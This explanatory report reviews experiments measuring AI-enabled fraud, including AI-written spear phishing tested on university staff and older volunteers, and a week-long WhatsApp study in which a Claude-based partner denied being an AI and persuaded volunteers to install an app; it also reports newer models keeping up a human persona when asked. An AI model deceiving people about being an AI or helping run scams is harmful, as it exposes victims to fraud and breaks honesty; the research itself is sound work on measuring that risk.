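# Truncated-harm studies of AI-enabled fraud and manipulation

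## What a truncated-harm study is and how it works

A truncated-harm study is an experiment in which researchers let a harmful process run on participants until just before it does real damage, then stop it and tell them the truth. The design suits cases where researchers need to see how people behave under a real threat but cannot ethically let the harm happen. In AI research, the threats are fraud and manipulation. Researchers want to know whether large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) make swindlers more effective, without letting participants lose their savings.

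The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues published a well-known example in 1966, with nurses instead of scam victims. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and asked each to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He ordered 20 mg for a patient, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list, but 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it. A hidden observer stopped them on the way to the patient, and the team debriefed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. The pills were sugar, so they would have been harmless even if the observer had failed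 to stop a nurse.

Hofling's experiment has the parts that every truncated-harm study needs. The harmful process was the telephoned order for an overdose. The stopping point, where researchers halt the process, was the nurse's approach to the bedside. The proxy outcome is what researchers record at that point to stand for the harm that would have followed. Hofling's team counted the nurses who set off with the drug and treated that count as the number of overdoses. A comparison group shows what happens without the factor under study. In debriefing, researchers explain to participants what they did and why, and address any remaining distress or false beliefs.

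The weak part of Hofling's study was its comparison group. In the experiment, 21 of 22 nurses complied with the caller. At another hospital, 33 nurses and student nurses read a description of the call and said what they would do, and 31 said they would refuse. This difference is a strong argument for staging such experiments, since people seem to be poor judges of their own compliance. But 21 of the 33 were students, and nobody in that group had to answer a caller or act in a hurry. It would have been fairer to telephone both groups and change one thing about the call. In studies of AI and fraud, the comparison group gets the same treatment without AI, or with a human in place of the AI.

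Fraud studies also differ from Hofling's in who would be harmed. The nurses Hofling deceived would have harmed a patient, whereas researchers who stage a scam deceive the person a real scam would hurt.

### The steps of a fraud

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) defines phishing as an attempt to acquire sensitive information fraudulently "by impersonating a trustworthy entity". In generic phishing, the offender sends everyone the same text, often a fake bank warning. In spear phishing, the offender tailors the message to one recipient, using details such as the person's bank, recent purchases or friends' names.

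In romance-baiting, which is much slower, the offender builds affection or friendship over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. They divide the scam into three stages: Hook (mass messages to find someone receptive who has money), Line (daily conversation to build trust) and Sinker (the fraudulent cryptocurrency platform).

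All these frauds go through the same steps, but at very different speeds. A phishing offender gains the victim's trust in seconds by posing as a bank or friend the victim already trusts. In romance-baiting, most of the offender's work is building trust.

| Step | What the offender does | Where a study can stop | Proxy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Sends an email, a "wrong number" text or a friend request | Before sending anything, by asking people how they would react | Stated intention |
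| Reply or click | Gets the target to answer or to open a link | When the link opens a harmless page | Click rate |
| Trust | Keeps up a friendship, or poses as someone familiar | After a fixed number of days of conversation | Scores on a trust questionnaire |
| Handing over data or money | Asks for a password, an installation or a transfer | When the person types the password, installs a harmless app or offers money | Share of people who comply |
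| Repeated payment | Shows false profits, invents fees, comes back for more | Nowhere, since the harm has already happened | None |

Much of the damage in romance-baiting occurs in the last row. Scammers first show victims small gains, which they can often withdraw, and then press them for larger sums. When victims try to take their money out, the scammers invent fees and freeze accounts. Gressel and colleagues put typical losses for such victims in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Researchers describe similar late stages in romance fraud. *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of that research, traces several stage models, including one by the psychologist Monica Whitty. The scam detector in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) is also based on her model. Whitty's model extends past the first big request for money, "the sting", to the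 continuation of the scam and then to re-victimisation, when offenders target the same person again.

People drop out between the stages of a scam, so the rate a study reports depends on where it stops. Jagatic and colleagues cite a survey by the research firm Gartner in which about 19% of respondents recalled clicking a link in a phishing message, while 3% admitted to giving up financial or personal information. A click rate also depends on whether researchers calculate it as a share of everyone they sent the message to or only of those whose mail system delivered it. A strict spam filter can make these two rates very different.

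Existing studies have stopped at most of the points in the table. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), at the cautious end, surveyed people about their intention to click and warns that the answers do not estimate real clicking. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) stopped at the click. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written lures across roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. Some recipients went on to enter data, and 34 of those later answered a questionnaire about why they had done so.

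Gressel and colleagues let the relationship develop further before ending their study. Their 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment platform. Stopping this late brings the proxy outcome closer to a loss, but it also requires deception that is more extensive and more intimate.

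### How often people give way, and how much AI helps

A study can measure how often targets fall for an AI-run scam, how much AI helps an offender, or both. A high click rate shows only that targets often fall for the scam, not how much AI helps the offender.

The results of Heiding and colleagues illustrate the difference. Spear-phishing emails produced entirely by AI had a click rate of 54%, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails with a human in the loop, and 12% for a set of arbitrary phishing emails. The fully AI-generated emails therefore did no better than the experts' emails, but drew four and a half times the click rate of the arbitrary ones. The groups were small, with 101 participants split among four, so one person's click shifts a group's figure by about four points. Neither comparison measures labour. The tool gathered information on each target and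 wrote the message without human work, which might matter more than the click rate to an offender who could never have paid an expert to study every victim.

Uplift, the usual word for this help, means how much more harm people can do with AI than with the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, lists other definitions. A RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserves the word for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for every claim of uplift to name the people, the AI, the outcome, the period and the counterfactual, meaning what those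 people would have had instead.

The counterfactual is harder to establish than it looks. In uplift studies on chemical and biological weapons, the control group usually has ordinary internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for that field, warns that search engines now contain AI, so the control group also receives part of the treatment. Any fraudster with a web browser has access to the same AI through search.

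AI can also help an offender at points the target never sees. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides fraud, from the criminal's side, into six stages: planning, reconnaissance, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the target, evading detection, and scaling up. A truncated-harm study records little beyond the engagement stage. In one Myanmar-based scam operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff only found and befriended victims. A model that merely matched those workers could still replace most of the staff. Whether syndicates would want that depends on price, and insiders told the researchers that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

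External validity is how far a result holds outside the study, for real criminals and real victims. Hofling's result did not hold when Rank and Jacobson changed the conditions in 1977. According to Simply Psychology, they telephoned 18 nurses with another overdose order, but the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give it. Because three conditions changed at once, nobody can say which mattered. Still, the 95% compliance in 1966 was evidently specific to a particular sort of call about an unknown drug, and not typical of nurses in general. The results of fraud studies may likewise not hold beyond their participants and settings, and they can also go out of date because the AI keeps changing. Gressel and colleagues built their agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer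 models have long since surpassed.

### The Indiana experiment

Researchers staged harmless scams well before language models could write them. The best-known early case is the experiment that Jagatic and colleagues ran at Indiana University in 2005 and described in *Social Phishing*. They wanted to measure a baseline success rate for phishing, which they say no earlier study had provided, and how much using a friend's name would increase it.

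The researchers first crawled social network sites with simple scripts and built a database of who knew whom. They then matched it against the university's address book so that every target was a student there, aged 18 to 24. Each target in the main group received an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, but the site's domain name was clearly different from the university's. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address.

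The researchers needed to know whether each password was genuine, since a suspicious student might type nonsense, but they did not want to store anyone's password. The site therefore passed each entry to the university's own authentication service and recorded only whether the service accepted it. An attack counted as a success only if the student followed the link and entered valid credentials. Students who logged in successfully saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Some came back and logged in many times.

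Of the 487 students who received a message that seemed to come from a friend, 349 (72%) gave up their credentials, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who received one from a stranger. The researchers had not expected the first figure to be so high, and they suspected the second was inflated because the stranger's email also carried a university address. The gap was wider among science students, where 77 of the 96 who thought a friend had written fell for the message, but none of the 17 in the control group did. These percentages are not estimates for the whole campus, because the team chose targets based on how much information they had published about themselves, so that they would resemble typical phishing victims more than typical students.

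Afterwards the researchers sent a debriefing message to everyone involved, including the 810 people whose email addresses they had forged. They also opened a blog for comments, where a vocal minority was furious. The university's institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on people, had approved the plan in advance.

Jagatic and colleagues kept the message constant, changed the apparent sender, and measured the difference between two groups. No AI wrote these emails, but a study of AI-enabled fraud follows the same logic, except that it changes the author of the message or the partner in the conversation. Automation has also advanced since the Indiana study, whose scripts could collect names and friendships. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built also profiles each target and writes the email.

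### Three views on measurement

Researchers now hold three main views on how to measure AI's part in fraud. Some favour the Indiana approach of sending harmless lures to ordinary inboxes, because people who suspect nothing react as they would to a real scam. Others study volunteers, who don't always know the study's true purpose. This allows days of supervised conversation. Mai and colleagues use no human targets and test what the models will do for someone posing as a criminal. The choice reflects five disagreements: whether a click or an installed app is good evidence of real losses, whether students and paid volunteers behave like the people scammers actually select, what AI should be compared with, when researchers may deceive people, and who should review such work before it starts.

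## The case for sending harmless scam messages to ordinary inboxes

The main argument for using ordinary inboxes is that most people see a phishing email while doing something else and give it a few seconds, whereas someone who knows that a study is about phishing looks for the trick. Heiding and colleagues observe that people are more attentive when a researcher asks them whether an email looks suspicious than when they browse their inbox on a normal working day. They therefore left phishing out of their recruitment material, expecting any mention of it to make participants suspicious and skew the results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Daniele Lain and colleagues describe a similar approach with 14,733 employees of one company, who knew that their employer sometimes ran phishing exercises but not that a study was under way.

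Supporters also think the test can be safe, because the link leads only to an explanation or a few questions. Many employers already send fake phishing emails to train their staff. Researchers can use these training programs to deliver their test messages, and can argue that the study adds little risk because the staff would have received similar emails anyway.

Sending harmless scam messages to ordinary inboxes gives researchers large samples. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a health-care organisation over eight months, and concluded that the usual training does little good. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) targeted 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed over 1,300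 employees of 20 organisations for a year and sent them more than 13,000 emails.

A message with a dead link can still cause harm. Lain's team had planned another email, a simulated "CEO fraud" in which a scammer poses as the chief executive, but the company cancelled it after it caused confusion internally.

### Small groups and wide margins

Heiding and colleagues recruited their 101 participants through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Recruits gave their university and field of work, and the team told them it would use this information to send them targeted marketing emails. It did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that it would log their clicks.

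The team then assigned each person at random to one of four groups. The first group received ordinary scam mail, which the researchers adapted from spam in their own inboxes. The human experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research work for everyone in the second group. For the third group, the AI tool wrote each person a separate email based on their projects, interests and colleagues. For the last group, a human checked the tool's work and could correct it. Only 8% of the web searches needed correcting, and most changes to the text involved a word or two.

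Anyone who clicked was taken to a survey that asked why. About a week later, the team asked everyone else the same questions. It also debriefed all participants and advised them on how to recognise phishing and remove personal information from the web.

| Email | Clicks | Click rate (share of people sent an email) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam mail | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
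| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

Each interval is the range of underlying click rates that fit the result reasonably well, calculated here from the published rate with the Wilson method for small samples. With 25 people and a rate near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25), or 10 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends almost twice that far in each direction.

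Even with this uncertainty, there is a clear gap between AI and ordinary scam mail of 42 points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 61. The comparison with human experts is much less informative. Heiding and colleagues write that the AI performed "on par" with the experts, but their data are consistent with an AI rate anywhere from 26 points below the experts' to 26 points above it. Before recruiting, the team calculated that it needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large effect, which is enough for the comparison with ordinary scam mail. Measuring the difference between AI and experts to within 10 points would require about 190 people in each group.

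A formatting error in the experts' emails adds to the doubt. In 11 of the 24, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 whose email was correct (38%). The numbers are too small to show that the error increased clicks. If it did, the email the experts meant to send would have scored below the 54% that the AI matched.

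The participants' explanations fit the idea that personal detail helped make the emails convincing. In each AI group, about 40% of those who answered the survey mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the group that got the ordinary scam mail.

Only 60 of the 101 participants were active after signing up, which Heiding and colleagues define as clicking or claiming the reward within a week. They suggest that some of the others may not check their email regularly, in which case the true rates would be even higher. That may be right, but someone who read the email, distrusted it and forgot about the gift card would also count as inactive.

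The claim that AI had caught up with experts also draws on an earlier experiment. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and four colleagues sent emails to 112 recruits. GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that humans wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant. A year later, the AI figure had risen to 54%, but the human figure had fallen to 54% and the figure for ordinary scam mail had dropped from 19–28% to 12%. Roughly half of the narrowing therefore came from the human emails doing worse, and the two experiments used different recruits and different texts. Heiding and colleagues extrapolated linearly from the two years to project that models would soon outperform experts, but two data points are weak evidence for a trend.

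The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 people and click rates, so it is not a second test of the result.

### Lures for older people

Older people's losses to fraud cause more alarm than those of students and university staff. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen (2025) cite in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*. The two researchers worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. Reuters journalist Steve Stecklow helped recruit the participants and interview them afterwards.

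The volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Each received one to three messages within a few days, and clicking a link led straight to a page that explained the study and asked some questions.

Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked (11%, 95% interval 6–18%). Heiding and Lermen describe these people as "successfully compromised", although they had only opened a harmless page. The team sent 268 emails, of which 12 (4.5%) drew a click. The rate per person depends on how many emails each person received and would probably rise with a fourth or fifth. The rate per email is better for comparing this study with others that sent one message per person. It may be a little low, since anyone who clicked once then learned what the study was about and was unlikely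 to click again.

Heiding and Lermen also break the clicks down by the AI model that wrote each email. Meta's models drew eight clicks from 91 emails, Grok three from 83 and Claude one from 22, while 40 emails from DeepSeek and 33 from GPT drew none. These add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total. The breakdown doesn't show which model deceives best, because there were so few clicks and the texts differed between models.

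The study sent nobody a human-written email or ordinary spam for comparison, so the 11% shows that some older people click on AI-written lures but not whether AI made them more likely to. The interviews give the result some connection to real scams. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, would recently have lost money in a real phishing scam if his bank had not refused the transaction.

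Heiding and Lermen think their result underestimates the danger, because volunteers may be more careful than usual when they know they are in an email study and receive several messages in quick succession. The same objection applies less strongly to the 101 recruits who expected marketing emails.

### A test across a whole university

Testing an employer's entire staff provides a much larger sample and doesn't rely on volunteers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. They reported the results in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, so staff received a general warning a week before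 the emails began and could not opt out. Neither institution involved has an ethics review board, and data-protection officers and university bodies approved the experiment.

The researchers began as an attacker would, by collecting staff addresses from the web. They found public information about the owners of 4,010 addresses and none for 3,731. People without public information could only receive generic phishing, and the team split them at random between a human-written and an AI-written version. The team randomly chose 100 of the people with public information to receive human-written spear phishing. It sorted the remaining 3,910 into three bands by the length of the profile the AI had compiled on each person, and randomly picked 200 people from each band to receive generic mail. The other 3,310 received AI-written spear phishing.

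The four kinds of email differed in author and in tailoring:

- The human-written generic email imitated a password reset, on the model of the university's earlier training exercises.
- The AI-written generic email was an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers chose from three drafts by GPT-4o.
- For human-written spear phishing, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing.
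- For AI-written spear phishing, small open models on the team's own hardware summarised web pages about each target, chose a suitable sender and wrote the message, at a cost of about three cents per email.

The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with unsuitable content. They sent the rest during working hours over two weeks, with the university's spam filter set to let them through. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise and posed no risk. The page also gave advice on recognising phishing and offered a short optional survey, which only 19 people completed. Staff received a debriefing message one week after the last email. The team analysed clicks only in aggregate, so that no employer could punish anyone for clicking.

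Czybik and colleagues say they calculate click rates from delivered emails, and they do for three of the four groups. But their 10.0% for AI-written spear phishing is a share of emails sent. The table gives both calculations.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published rate | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
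| Spear phishing, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The denominator matters because dead addresses were unevenly spread. A fifth of the AI-written generic emails never arrived, compared with 4% of the AI-written spear phishing. The inconsistency is minor and slightly understates the researchers' main finding, but it makes their ratios hard to follow. Among delivered emails, AI-written spear phishing had 2.6 times the click rate of the two generic emails combined (10.4% against 3.9%). Among all sent emails, the ratio is 3.0. The paper gives 2.74, which can be reproduced only by also counting clicks on human-written spear phishing. The summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where Czybik works, gives 2.4, which matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for human-written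 generic mail.

All of these ratios probably overstate the effect of tailoring, because the AI wrote personal emails only to staff with public information, and those staff also clicked more often on generic mail (32 of 547 delivered, or 5.9%). Among them, AI tailoring still multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.5), a clear effect that an attacker could obtain cheaply.

The human-written emails had a click rate 2.3 times as high as the AI's. Only 99 of them arrived, but their 95% interval of 17–34% lies well above the AI's 9.4–11.5%. Two differences in method may explain why Heiding and colleagues found no difference between human and AI emails. Their experts wrote one message for a whole group, while the researcher in Braunschweig wrote to each person separately. Their AI emails also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than the ones Czybik's team ran locally.

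Overall click rates on fully automated spear phishing differ just as widely, at 54% for Heiding's recruits and about 10% for the Braunschweig staff. Heiding's recruits had signed up for emails and supplied their field of work. The Braunschweig staff had just received training material and been told to delete anything suspicious. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from the people, the warning or the model. A click rate from one inbox test therefore poorly predicts the rate in another population, and the comparisons between randomly assigned groups within each study are more useful.

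### Why the fullest profiles drew the fewest clicks

Czybik and colleagues expected the AI's emails to be more convincing when it could find out more about the recipient, but the staff with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest. The table compares click rates for personalized and generic emails in each band of profile length, as shares of delivered emails, with both generic versions combined.

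| Length of public profile | AI-written spear phishing | Generic mail |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

People with long profiles clicked on the generic email exactly as often as people with short ones, which gives little support to one possible explanation, that people with a large public presence are more careful with email in general. The comparison is rough, with only ten clicks in each band, but it suggests that the tailoring failed for people with long profiles, who clicked on personal emails at a barely higher rate than on generic ones.

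Czybik and colleagues blame the way the model handled the extra material. They compared the words in the source text, the profile and the finished email. When the model had little information, it tended to repeat the few facts it had found, and the email stayed short and specific, but when it had a lot, it paraphrased and strayed from the source. Among emails based on long profiles, 70% shared almost none of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The researchers conclude that the emails became vaguer and so less convincing.

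The explanation is plausible, but the measurements behind it are weak. The median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 0.17 for long profiles and 0.18 for the others, and an email of ordinary length will repeat a smaller share of a longer profile anyway. The researchers also didn't test whether a more specific email would have persuaded those people. Most of the messages were conference invitations, requests to collaborate and similar university business. Another possible explanation is that people with long public profiles receive so many genuine invitations of this kind that they ignore most of them.

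*Engineered Persuasion*, a survey of 180 working adults in the United States, offers some indirect support for the researchers' account. Participants entered their job title, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, and GPT-4o used varying amounts of this information to write simulated phishing emails for them to judge. Each additional level of detail raised the odds of a participant choosing to open the link by 28%. Participants found a message more credible when its details matched their work and more suspicious when they were wrong or vague. These participants had supplied accurate facts about themselves, whereas the AI in Braunschweig had to extract them from web pages and sometimes mixed up people with similar names.

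### Larger field tests of generic phishing

Earlier inbox tests of AI-written phishing reached more people but did not tailor the messages to individuals. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany and colleagues imitated a university's internal mail and found AI-written emails at least as effective as those written by its communications professionals. Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with employees of three organisations, comparing traditional phishing, QR codes and AI-written emails. According to Czybik and colleagues, it covered 36,699 people, and click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Czybik and colleagues also list a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski with 23,743 participants. These studies are strong evidence that AI can write a serviceable mass email. But people could already write such emails and send them to thousands, so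 the studies are less informative about what AI adds than the Braunschweig comparison between generic and personal mail.

Some people in the security industry now doubt whether clicks are the right measure. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked credentials and reports of suspicious mail as well as clicks.

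### A text-message study that reached no phones

In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), no message reached anyone's phone, and nobody clicked on anything. A journal published the study in August 2026, and newspaper coverage the next month made it sound like a new field result. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), citing Brigham Young University in Utah, reported that AI-generated messages "fooled people 28% of the time", compared with 21% for messages by humans.

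The researchers asked 25 people for details such as their job, their hobbies and something they had recently posted about online. GPT-4 and 99 students then wrote text messages for each of them from the same short instructions. The students had some training in phishing and about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, and the researchers discarded about a third of the results as incomplete or unusable. In an interview, each participant received 12 messages printed on paper, six from each source. The participant ranked them from most to least likely to draw a click and marked the point above which they would intend to click.

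Participants placed 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages above that point and 32 of the students' 150. The difference of 6.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's (p = 0.147), so the study does not establish that the AI was more convincing. Message length may explain some of the difference, since participants favoured longer messages. The gap shrank once the researchers allowed for length and topic. Topic had a clearer effect than authorship. Participants said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, against 19% for hobbies and 17% for social media posts.

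Francia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not estimate real click rates and that they gave up some realism so that participants could consent. *Engineered Persuasion*, from the same group, explains most clearly why they stayed out of real inboxes. Testing emails that name a person's coworkers and projects would have meant sending highly personal deceptions into real workplaces, with possible consequences for colleagues who had not consented. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also used a survey, because measuring the effect on real targets "raises substantial ethical concerns". None of these researchers disputes the main premise of the case for inbox tests.

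## The case for experiments on volunteers who know they are in a study

An inbox test records a click, which takes a second, but the most costly frauds depend on days or weeks of conversation. Researchers who prefer to work with volunteers argue that the test misses most of what AI might add to such a fraud: winning someone's confidence, calming their doubts and choosing the moment to ask for something. A click shows that someone failed to spot a deceptive message, but it reveals little about whether a conversation changed what they believed or would do for the sender.

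With volunteers, researchers can measure trust or belief directly, keep the whole transcript and randomly assign each person's conversation partner. They can also screen out people at risk of distress, step in if a conversation goes badly and explain everything afterwards. Supporters think these protections justify taking the manipulation further than researchers could when emailing strangers.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows how researchers can measure effects in depth and repair harm when volunteers know they are in a study. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. Everyone who heard the case for the theory then read a warning that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which a fresh copy of the model went through the transcript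 and rebutted each false claim. The researchers measured belief before the first conversation, after it, and again after the correction. An inbox study has no comparable check, and in Braunschweig hardly anyone answered the survey.

### A week of messages with two partners

The WhatsApp study by Gressel and colleagues resembles romance-baiting more closely than any inbox test does. They describe it as the first study of a week-long relationship in which people did not know their partner was a language model. They recruited 36 people through the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, and 10 of the other 32 withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. The remaining 22 participants were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries.

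The team told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners, one human and one AI. Blinding means keeping participants unaware of which treatment they are getting, and these volunteers also did not know that an AI was involved.

Both partners followed a seven-day agenda the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, though the conversations stayed platonic. The human partners were recruited from the university and had six hours of training. The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside a program that paced its replies, kept summaries of earlier days and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. The researchers told it to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a different harmless app.

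Before learning about the AI, the volunteers answered the same questions about each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions came from established questionnaires on emotional trust (such as whether the volunteer could confide in the partner), reliability, trust online and feelings of connection. The researchers averaged the ratings into an overall trust score.

The AI scored 3.78 on average for overall trust and the humans 3.31, according to Andy Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). Gressel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for this gap, meaning that one at least as large would arise by chance in about seven of every thousand such studies if people trusted both kinds of partner equally. That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points for the gap. The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and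 connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher for reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those differences.

The volunteers also wrote to the AI much more than to the human, sending it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One volunteer called the AI's companionship "almost addictive".

### What 22 people can show about compliance

In the most widely quoted result, 46% of the 22 volunteers (about ten people) did what the AI asked on the last day, and 18% (about four) did what the human asked.

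Both totals come from the same 22 people, because every volunteer had both partners. An unusually obliging volunteer therefore adds to both totals and cannot create a false gap between them. However, the comparison depends only on the volunteers who agreed to one request and refused the other, because those who agreed to both or refused both give no sign of which partner was more persuasive.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report no test of it and do not say how many people agreed to both requests. Ten people agreed to one request and four to the other, so anywhere from zero to four people could have agreed to both.

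| Agreed to both | Agreed to AI only | Agreed to human only | Refused both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

We calculated the p-values for this report using the exact version of McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no answers. If the two partners were equally persuasive, each person who agreed to only one request would be equally likely to have agreed to either partner's. The probability that six such people would all agree to the same partner's request is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03.

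The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only in the first row, which assumes that everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. If agreeing to one request were unrelated to agreeing to the other, about two people would have agreed to both (10 × 4 ÷ 22 = 1.8). Some people are more obliging than others, so the true number was probably between two and four, and the p-value between 0.03 and 0.11. The gap is 27 percentage points. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 9 to 46 points in the first row. In the last row, it runs from 4 points in the humans' favour to 59 in the AI's. The AI probably did do better, but its advantage could have been slight or very large.

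The trust scores are stronger evidence, since all 22 people contribute to them.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. After the questionnaires, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked the volunteers which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and compare it to the way scam victims see the warning signs once they know the truth. Greenberg reports that only one volunteer had worked it out unaided. To choose correctly, the volunteers must have noticed some difference between the partners, though hindsight may well explain why the answer suddenly seemed obvious. Several had briefly suspected an AI during the week and accepted its denials. A lingering suspicion could have made someone more wary of the app, or less wary if they thought the request was part of the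 experiment.

The volunteers had some reason to take it that way, because their instructions said that both partners would introduce themselves as part of the study team. A request to install software seems less risky from somebody connected to a university project than from a stranger online. This introduction would have helped the human partners as much as the AI, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it may have raised both compliance rates.

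### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the study was out of date. A spokesperson told Greenberg that it used a model from early 2025 that is no longer available and "does not reflect the current state of our safeguards". Anthropic said it had since introduced new systems for detecting fraud, and that before every launch it now uses simulated conversations to test how Claude handles romance scams. Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of them.

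The researchers answered that the 97% probably applies to conversations that include the request for a fake investment. Their own agent only made friends, which gives a safeguard much less to detect. They had also recently repeated part of their work with newer models, instructing them to pose as humans and then asking whether they were AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner said it was unethical to deceive people. But when the questioner only asked whether they were a bot or an AI, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude in none.

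Anthropic is right that the compliance figures do not apply to its current models, but the result is still not reassuring. A newer model might refuse the task more often, but if it accepted, people might also enjoy talking to it more. Nobody has repeated the week of conversation with a current model, so the net effect is unknown.

### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has been testing its models' persuasiveness on volunteers since at least 2024. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on one of its openly available models, describes several such tests, some with samples of 100 people. In one, the model tried to get people to donate money to charity. In another, it argued for wrong answers to questions, and did significantly worse than a human. In a third, volunteers thought the chatbot would help them learn something, but it tried to get them to take a particular action.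 Every model tested persuaded some of these volunteers, which *Gemma 2* attributes in part to "the trusted setting of a study on Prolific", a website that recruits paid participants.

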